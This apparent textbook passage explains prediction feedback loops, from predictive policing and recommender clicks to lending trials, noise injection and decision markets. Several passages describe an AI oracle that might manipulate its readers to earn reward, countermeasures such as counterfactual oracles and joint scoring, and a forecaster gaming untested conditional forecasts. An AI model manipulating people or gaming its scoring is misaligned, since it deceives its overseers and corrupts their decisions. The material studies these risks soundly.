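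They model the loop with an urn of coloured balls. A city has two neighbourhoods, A and B, and one officer. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A and each black ball for one in B. Every day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Send the officer to the neighbourhood of that colour.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.

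The share of red balls is the software's estimate of A's share of crime, and also the chance that the officer goes there.

If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, so it cannot be used to tell whether the rates are equal. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, which gives a 20% chance that one neighbourhood or the other ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. If the urn starts with more balls, the final share is likely to be closer to the starting share, so a bias in the old records tends to persist.

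If the crime rates differ at all, the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets every patrol. If an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, a fair division would give B about 52% of patrols, but B ends up with all of them. When patrols are evenly divided, B gains on average 11 new records for every 10 in A. The extra records bring B more patrols, which add still more records.

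If an urn starts with one ball of each colour and both colours grow at their expected rates, B's share reaches 90% only after about 30 billion recorded crimes. For neighbourhoods this similar, early random drift is a more realistic concern than the eventual limit. Runaway growth is faster when the rates differ more or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day and removed 1% of the balls each day. The first neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 days it was receiving all of them.

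Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can report a crime no matter where the officer is. If reports and discoveries count equally and residents report crime at its true rate, the formula in the paper gives the first neighbourhood about 60% of patrols. That is much closer to 56.7%, but more time would not remove the remaining error.

The proposed correction discards some of the discovered crimes. When the officer discovers a crime, the software draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the second ball has the other colour. Suppose A receives 90% of patrols and both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. The software discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. New records then arrive at the same rate from both, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The drawback is that the software discards 82% of all discoveries.

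Ensign and colleagues also tested this correction on PredPol's algorithm, in 300 simulated years for each pair of neighbourhoods. With the correction, the predictions were still very noisy, but they fluctuated around the correct shares instead of varying wildly from one run to the next. The correction relies on patrols discovering crime at its true rate. If officers are more likely to record the same offence in one neighbourhood than in the other, discarding records in proportion to patrols won't remove the difference.

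Selective records can reverse an existing bias instead of exaggerating it. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) describes conditions under which this happens in police searches, where officers learn whether someone is carrying contraband only if they search them. If officers search one group on weaker suspicion, a larger share of those searches finds nothing. A model trained on the share of searches that find contraband may then rate that group as less risky. The urn, by contrast, counts discoveries without dividing them by the number of visits, so extra patrols can only make a neighbourhood look worse.

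### Checks against crimes that residents report

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's records of drug crime. They estimated where drug use took place from a public health survey and a synthetic population. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. When Lum and Isaac added the crimes discovered by simulated patrols to the records, the predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use. This is good evidence that the algorithm can reproduce a bias in its data. But Oakland's police weren't using it, and the survey measured drug use rather than the drug offences that police record.

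Field trials in Los Angeles gave more favourable results. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), George Mohler and colleagues report that officers received maps from the algorithm on randomly chosen days and from a crime analyst on the others. Across these trials and a similar test in Kent, England, the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. Patrols that used its maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that used the analysts' maps had no significant effect.

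The Los Angeles trials covered burglary and vehicle crime, which victims often report themselves, so the labels were fairly independent of the patrols. For the same reason, the trials provide little evidence about drug crime, where the feedback loop should be strongest. They were also too short to show the effects of years of retraining. Some of the researchers had founded PredPol and had a financial interest in the result.

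In a 2023 investigation for the news organisation The Markup, Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu compared 23,631 of the software's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

The result is unlikely to be due to patrols preventing the predicted crimes, because the analysis covered places that the police had not patrolled, and a police captain said the department had hardly used the software. The analysis also counted a prediction as a failure if the crime happened but was not reported. However, the predictions would look accurate only if hundreds of crimes went unreported for each one reported.

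The lack of a baseline is a more serious objection. Each prediction covered a small area during a single shift, and any given type of crime is rare at that scale. If a typical area had one burglary every 2,000 shifts, random predictions would succeed 0.05% of the time, and a success rate of 0.1% would be twice as good as chance. The figures refute any claim that officers could expect to find a crime where the software sent them, but not the claim from Los Angeles that the algorithm predicts more crime than an analyst does.

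### Clicks on what the system displayed

Recommendation systems have the same gap in their records, because people can only click on items they see. Suppose a video site uses model A and wants to know whether model B would be better. Users would click on 10% of A's recommendations and 15% of B's if they saw them all, but the site has shown only a fifth of B's. If the tester counts every video without a click as a failure, B's measured success rate is 15% × 0.2, or 3%, and A seems more than three times as good. A model that copied A's choices would score higher on this test than one that improved on them. Counting only the videos that users saw avoids this error, but then the test covers only the videos that both models recommended.

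The loop can also change what people watch. Chaney and colleagues (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated several recommendation systems that trained on clicks their own recommendations had influenced. Users' behaviour became more alike without a matching gain in how much they benefited. *T-RECS* (2021), which describes a tool for repeating such simulations, explains how to isolate the effect by comparing a system that trains once, after 50 start-up steps, with one that keeps retraining on new clicks until step 100. The simulated users choose items based on an imperfect idea of what they would enjoy and on each item's position in the list. The researchers set these rules, so the simulation shows what the loop can do but not how strong its effect is on a real platform.

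Measuring that requires people's reactions to videos the system would not have chosen for them. Chongming Gao and colleagues collected such data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou for *KuaiRec* (2022), in which 1,411 users saw almost all of 3,327 videos. They then hid parts of this record to test how missing reactions affect an evaluation. The ranking of recommendation methods changed with how much data they hid and how they chose it. Filling in the missing reactions with estimates solved the problem only in some cases.

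## Randomised, withheld and conditional predictions as tests

Few companies can show every user almost every video. A more practical way to obtain missing outcomes is to decide a small share of cases at random. A bank can lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, and a video site can randomly raise or lower some of its predictions slightly. Because these random choices don't depend on an applicant's finances or a video's quality, they can be used to separate the effect of a decision or prediction from everything else that influences the outcome.

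### Random approvals

The lender's model predicted that 20% of the rejected applicants would default. Suppose the bank now picks 50 of these applicants at random and lends to them. Four default, or 8%, with a margin of about 7.5 percentage points:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 50) ≈ 0.075

The formula for held-out tests would give a margin of about 19 points, because it doesn't account for rare outcomes varying less. The narrower margin is only approximate with so few defaults. An exact calculation gives a range of 2.2% to 19.2%, which just excludes the model's 20%. Fifty random loans can therefore refute a claim that ordinary loans could not refute, however many were made.

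If the bank makes 1,000 random loans and 80 borrowers default, the margin of error falls to about 1.7 percentage points. The range of possible default rates for all applicants then narrows from 3–43% without random approvals to 5.5–6.9%, if the 5% rate among approved applicants is taken as exact.

The bank loses money on the 80 defaults, minus whatever it earns from the 920 people who repay. If the model had been right, there would have been about 200 defaults. The bank could limit its losses by making the loans small, but people may repay small loans more reliably than large ones, so the result might not hold for ordinary loans. The bank also has to choose the applicants at random, because if a loan officer picks the 50 most promising, their default rate is little evidence about the rest.

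### Evaluating a different policy from the same records

The bank can also use random approvals to estimate how another lending policy would have performed, as long as it recorded the probability of each approval. Let p be the probability that the bank would approve a certain applicant, q the probability under the new policy, and y the outcome, with 1 for default and 0 for repayment. For n applicants, the estimate is:

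defaults per applicant = (1/n) × sum over approved applicants of (q/p)·y

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Each approved applicant stands in for similar people whom the bank refused by chance. Suppose 10,000 people apply. The bank approves 6,000 of them as usual, and 300 default. It approves each of the other 4,000 with a probability of 5%, which gives 200 loans and 16 defaults. To estimate what would happen if the bank approved everyone, each of those 16 defaults counts 20 times:

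(300 + 20 × 16) / 10,000 = 6.2%

The estimate becomes less reliable as the probability of approval falls. If the bank approved only 0.5% of the 4,000, it would make about 20 loans to them, and each default would count 200 times. One more or one fewer default would change the estimate by 2 percentage points.

If the bank approves none of the 4,000, p is zero and the ratio q/p is undefined. A program that added up only the available records would calculate 300/10,000, or 3%, the lowest figure in the possible range. The records would still be enough to evaluate a stricter policy, because such a policy would approve only people the bank already lends to.

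### Adding noise to live predictions

Random approvals reveal outcomes that a rejection would have hidden. When the prediction changes the outcome, the developer has to vary the prediction instead. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a search engine that predicts which results are news. The model has learned that news gets many clicks. If the search engine features results the model rates as news, they get more clicks, and the model then rates them even higher.

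Their method is to add a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it, and to check whether that number has any influence on the model's next prediction for the same item. If feedback is proportional to the prediction, its strength b is the slope of a regression of the next prediction on the noise:

b = covariance of noise and next prediction / variance of noise

Randomly changing predictions separates feedback from drift, which Hardt's calculation from successive retraining steps could not do. Suppose a video platform raises its predictions for a random half of its videos and lowers them for the other half, by 0.05 hours in each case. If b is 0.5, the next predictions for the raised half will be 0.05 hours higher on average than those for the lowered half. If watch times are growing only because videos are becoming more popular, they will grow equally in both halves and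 the difference will be about zero.

The developer doesn't need to know how the feedback reaches the model. Because the noise comes from a random number generator, it can be related to the next prediction only by coincidence or because the published prediction affected something the model later measured. The effect could pass through the position of a video on the page, another model that uses the prediction as an input, or a route that nobody has thought of. Wager and colleagues designed the method for large industrial systems in which many models feed into one another and engineers can't list every route in advance.

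Coincidence matters less as the number of predictions n grows:

standard error of b = (standard deviation of next predictions) / (standard deviation of noise × √n)

Suppose the next predictions for 10,000 videos have a standard deviation of 0.5 hours and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 hours. The standard error is then 0.1, so an estimate of 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 0.2. The developer can reduce the standard error by using each video's current prediction to forecast its next one, and relating the remainder to the noise. If the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.1 hours, the standard error falls to 0.02.

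Wager and colleagues also extended the method to feedback that follows a curve or jumps at a threshold. They tested it on about 100,000 records from a search engine's logs, using half to train a classifier and half to simulate feedback. They simulated the feedback with about six rules that raised some of the classifier's inputs whenever its prediction was above a threshold. Over five simulated periods, the method recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the rules violated its assumption that feedback adds an amount to the next prediction. The researchers specified where the method should look for a jump, and they had created the feedback themselves. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can detect this kind of feedback, but it doesn't show how much feedback the search engine itself had.

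Adding noise to predictions can't reveal an effect that is the same for every prediction. If publishing any prediction at all adds 0.1 hours to a video's watch time, the half of the videos with raised predictions gains as much as the half with lowered ones. The noise also makes each published prediction slightly less accurate, and small noise provides evidence only about predictions close to the usual ones.

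### What recorded predictions can reveal

Organisations often have years of records but have never added noise to their predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when such records are enough to work out how predictions affected outcomes.

The difficulty is that most models always give the same prediction for the same inputs. Suppose a bank's model predicts a higher risk for applicants with more debt, and the bank charges them more interest. If they default more often, the cause could be the debt, the interest or both. The bank has no records of people with the same debt and a different prediction, so it can't separate the two. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that without further assumptions, even unlimited data from such a model can't identify the effect of its predictions. They describe three situations in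 which the data can:

- The predictions are partly random. People with the same features then receive different predictions, and the developer can compare their outcomes. The records can be used to evaluate a new model if each of its predictions is one that similar people had some chance of receiving.
- The predictions follow a more complicated pattern than the direct effect of the features. For example, if debt itself raises the default rate in a straight line but the predictions follow a curve, any curve in the default rate must come from the predictions. If it bends half as much as they do, each extra point of predicted risk adds half a point of real risk.
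- The predictions come in steps. If the model rates everyone with a credit score below 600 as high risk, applicants with scores of 599 and 600 are almost identical but receive different predictions. A fall in the default rate from 12% to 9% at that point suggests that a high-risk rating adds about 3 points.

Only randomisation avoids strong assumptions about how debt affects default. In the second case, the records would look the same if the direct effect of debt were itself curved. In the third, the comparison applies to people near a score of 600, and it extends to others only if the prediction has the same effect on everyone.

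In all three cases, the organisation must have recorded its predictions. Without that record, a developer would be trying to measure the effect of a treatment without knowing who received it. If the bank had kept an old model and all its inputs, it could recompute fixed predictions, but not randomised ones. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang point out that standard research datasets rarely include the predictions.

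They tested the idea on census records with simulated effects of predictions on income. When the predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, forecasts of a new model's effects were less accurate with the predictions as an input than without them. When any one of the three conditions held, including the predictions made the forecasts about as accurate as those from a model trained on data from the new model's own deployment, and even a small amount of noise was enough to achieve this.

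This analysis assumes that predictions change outcomes but not features, and that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. It does not cover a shop that fails because its competitor got a cheaper loan. Randomisation may also be impractical. In lending, random predictions would mean random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang say regulation currently prevents this.

### An experiment on search results

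Outsiders can sometimes randomise the output of a system they don't control. A search engine's ranking, for example, is in effect a prediction of which results people will find useful. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt wrote a browser extension, Powermeter, that rearranged search results before users saw them. It picked an arrangement at random for each search, so the researchers could measure how much the ranking itself influenced clicks. Over five months, they recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google, by 85 participants.

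Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24%. Swapping it with the third result reduced its share to about 16%.

In every arrangement, the top result got the most clicks on average. A search engine that checked its ranking against its own click records would therefore find support for any of these orders. The random swaps also showed that the usual order is informative, because Google's first choice got more clicks at the top than other results did when they took its place. Ordinary click records mix the effect of a result's position with the effect of the result itself.

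The researchers recruited people they knew or had contacted directly, so the participants may not be typical. However, the European Commission's antitrust decision against Google reported an effect of similar size for a two-position drop in the UK. The researchers also had to assume that a rearranged page doesn't change how someone treats later searches, so they kept their changes small. An experiment on Bing for the Commission's case had to stop after a week because users noticed the drop in quality.

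### Trials that randomise who sees a model

A hospital can run a trial in which some randomly chosen doctors see the model's predictions while others work as before. This is an alternative to adding noise to the predictions, which is hard to do when a prediction is that someone is dying. In the radiotherapy example, about half of the patients with fast-growing tumours would survive if their doctors worked without the model, compared with 30% if their doctors used it. With 1,000 such patients in each group, the margin of error on this 20-point difference would be about 4 points. A trial follows both groups at the same time, unlike a comparison with earlier years.

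It is usually better to randomise doctors or whole hospitals than individual patients. A doctor who sees predictions for some patients may learn from them and treat the others differently, which would hide part of the effect. The drawback is that patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. If 20 hospitals contribute 100 patients each and outcomes within a hospital have a correlation of 0.02, the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 670 independent ones:

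2,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.02) ≈ 670

A trial tests the effect of using a model, which depends on more than the model's accuracy. An accurate sepsis alert won't help if doctors already know which patients are ill or ignore the alert, while an inaccurate one might help because nurses check on patients more often. A third group with alerts at random times would show whether any benefit came from the predictions or the extra attention.

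Ben-Michael and colleagues, for example, reported a completed bail trial in which risk assessments did not make judges' decisions more accurate. The result applies to those judges and the way they used the assessments. A court that trained its judges differently, or required them to follow the score, would be testing a different use of the same predictions.

### Forecasts that nobody acts on

The hospital can also test the model's accuracy on the group treated without it, by running the model on those patients and keeping the predictions secret. Nobody can act on the predictions, so they can't influence the outcomes. This removes only the influence of the model under test. Decisions based on older tests can still distort the outcomes, as they do for coma patients.

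Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose building the same idea into a system's training. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI system that can only answer questions. They worry that a very capable oracle could gain rewards by giving answers that manipulate the people who read them. Their "counterfactual oracle" works in four steps:

1. The oracle gives an answer o to a question about some future quantity F, such as a company's profit.
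2. With a small probability, an "erasure event" hides the answer from everyone.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

If I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is:

reward = I × S(F, o)

S is a proper scoring rule, such as negative squared error, which means that an honest forecast earns the highest expected score. Since an answer that people read earns nothing, the oracle can't raise its reward by influencing them. Its best strategy is to forecast what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

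That forecast can be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6 without a published prediction, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing this raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The correct published prediction would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but training did not push the network towards that number.

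The method is also slow, because the oracle learns only from erased answers. If 1% of answers are erased, it takes about 10,000 questions to get 100 scored forecasts. After an erasure, people can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict how people will react to the second oracle's answer. Some questions also have no outcome unless somebody acts. To ask whether a treatment will work, people must be prepared to try it even when they haven't seen the answer.

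*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. No real answers have to be hidden, but the forecasts then depend on how accurately that model describes a world in which nobody reads them.

### A separate forecast for each response

A forecaster can avoid withholding forecasts by making a separate one for each way people might respond. Climate scientists do this when they project temperatures under several scenarios for future emissions. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use a simplified epidemic to explain the advantage.

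Suppose a large Covid-19 outbreak will happen unless officials order social distancing, and they order it whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. No single forecast can be right, because officials will prevent the outbreak if the forecast is high and allow it if the forecast is low. But the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and both predictions remain correct when officials respond by ordering distancing.

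This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the officials' decision. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, the number of cases without an order will depend on the forecast. The forecaster would then need further conditions, such as how many people stay at home. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecaster knows only which factors can influence which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome. They also mention that some Covid-19 forecasters instead predicted only a short time ahead, when new measures would have had little effect.

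Conditional forecasts can be only partly tested. Suppose a model forecasts few cases with distancing and many without it. If officials order distancing and few cases follow, that supports the first forecast. The second cannot be scored, because nobody observes what would have happened without distancing. It could have been a serious exaggeration, and the officials' decision may have depended on it.

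A forecaster can exploit this. Suppose a company will run whichever of two advertising campaigns is forecast as more likely to succeed, and the true chances of success are 50% for the first and 25% for the second. If the forecaster reports these figures, the company runs the first campaign, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first, the company runs the second, and the expected squared error is only 0.19, because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The 25% forecast is accurate, and the false 20% forecast is never tested because the company doesn't run the first campaign.

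Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to pay the forecaster according to how well the chosen campaign does. The forecaster then wants the company to run the better campaign, but forecasts of 99% and 1% would earn as much as forecasts of 50% and 25%, so high earnings aren't evidence of accuracy. The second is to subtract the part of the error that comes from the event's own uncertainty, which the company can estimate from repeated outcomes. The honest forecaster and the dishonest one would then both have an expected error of zero, so lying would neither help nor hurt a forecaster's expected score.

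*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) makes forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to influence outcomes, even though the environment rewarded doing so. In models that had already learned to influence outcomes, competitive training removed this behaviour faster and more fully than taking away the reward did.

### Why decision markets need some randomness

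The same problem affects decision markets, in which people bet on the results of each option before somebody chooses one. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert only raises A's figure to 70%, the manager still hires B, the bets on A are void, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also lowers B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert is rewarded for improving the forecast about A.

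Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make honest forecasting the only best strategy if and only if every option has some chance of being selected. If the manager will never hire A, an expert's opinion of A doesn't affect what they expect to earn from any report. Two experts who disagree only about A therefore expect the same earnings from each report, so no payment rule can make honesty the only best strategy for both.

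Their solution is to choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the option chosen. If the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time, scores for the likely choice are multiplied by about 1.05 and those for the unlikely choice by 20. On average, each forecast then counts exactly once, so experts gain nothing by influencing the decision. The bank's inverse-probability weights work the same way.

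*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapts this to ordinary trading. A contract on the unlikely developer pays $20 if the manager hires that person and the project finishes on time, and nothing otherwise. If the developer has a 5% chance of being hired and a 70% chance that the project would then finish on time, the contract is worth 0.05 × 0.7 × $20 = $0.70, so traders can still read its price as a probability.

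This requires the manager to sometimes hire the person with the worse forecast. Reducing the 5% to 0.1% would make that rarer, but the manager would then have to multiply scores for the unlikely choice by 1,000, and the largest possible loss would grow accordingly. The guarantee also assumes that experts care only about their average earnings and trust the manager to follow the random draw. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking experts to forecast something that managers will observe whichever option they choose. This removes the need for random choices, but the forecasts are useful only if the substitute is closely related to the real outcome.

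Without randomisation, prices can mislead even if nobody tries to manipulate them. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight imagines a market on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but a contract on B is worth more to a trader who expects others to discover which type it is. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

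According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, somebody set up this bet on the prediction site Manifold, and traders quickly pushed coin B to 90%. This was only one market on an artificial question, but it shows that the effect can occur in practice. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets, considers the flaw minor. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he traces the bias to information that arrives between the price and the decision, and notes that prices conditional on random decisions would also solve the problem. Dynomight agrees that solutions exist but says they all have drawbacks.

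### Refutation rules fixed in advance

A developer can still weaken any of these tests by deciding afterwards what counts as a failure. Before making its random loans, the bank should write down how many it will make and what result would refute the model. For example, it could commit to 1,000 loans and reject the 20% prediction if 175 or fewer borrowers default. If the prediction were right, so few defaults would occur less than 3% of the time. Without a fixed number of loans, the bank might keep lending until an unlucky run of defaults seemed to support its model.

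*How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes a prediction that failed under a rule of this kind on AITRAP, a platform where language-model agents explore six problem areas by adding entries to a shared record. A bridge is an entry that builds on one from another area. In October 2026, five of the first nine bridges came from a single branch of the record, and a participant registered a prediction that this branch would keep its majority.

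The first version of the claim was too vague to test because the claimant hadn't defined a bridge or specified which data would settle the question. After other agents challenged it, the claimant revised it three times. The final rule was to count all the bridges once there were at least 20, and to refute the claim if fewer than half came from the branch. If there were still fewer than 20 by November 25, the claim would fail automatically.

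The count on October 25 found that only 9 of 79 bridges (11.4%) came from the branch, so the claimant declared the claim refuted and gave up the stake attached to it. The platform had no way to mark a claim as refuted, so the claimant had to post the result as an ordinary entry.

The rule also required the counting program to classify the nine original bridges correctly before anyone used it on the rest. The first version failed this check because it compared a shortened identifier with full ones, so it never found a match and reported 0 of 79. That figure would have led to the same verdict for the wrong reason, and the same mistake could have made a true claim look false.

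Lei and Lei suggest that the sudden change happened because the platform changed its rewards on October 21. The total number of bridges then grew much faster than the number from the branch. The claimant could have argued that the claim still held under the old rewards, which is the kind of rescue that Lakatos described. But the rule had no such exception, and Lei and Lei present their explanation only as a hypothesis. Agents could also read the claim while deciding where to build, so it may have influenced its own outcome.

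The verdict is clear because it is based on a full count. A claim about how the network behaves in general would be less certain, since many bridges shared the same creator or starting point. When Lei and Lei allowed for shared starting points, the 95% range for the branch's share was 0.8% to 53.3%. The claimant had also seen the first nine bridges before choosing the final rule, although the rule was fixed more than three days before the count.

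Lei and Lei propose that the rate at which claimants refute their own claims could indicate how accountable a community of agents is. They acknowledge that a single case on one platform can't establish this. A low rate could mean that claimants avoid admitting mistakes, or that most of their claims are true.
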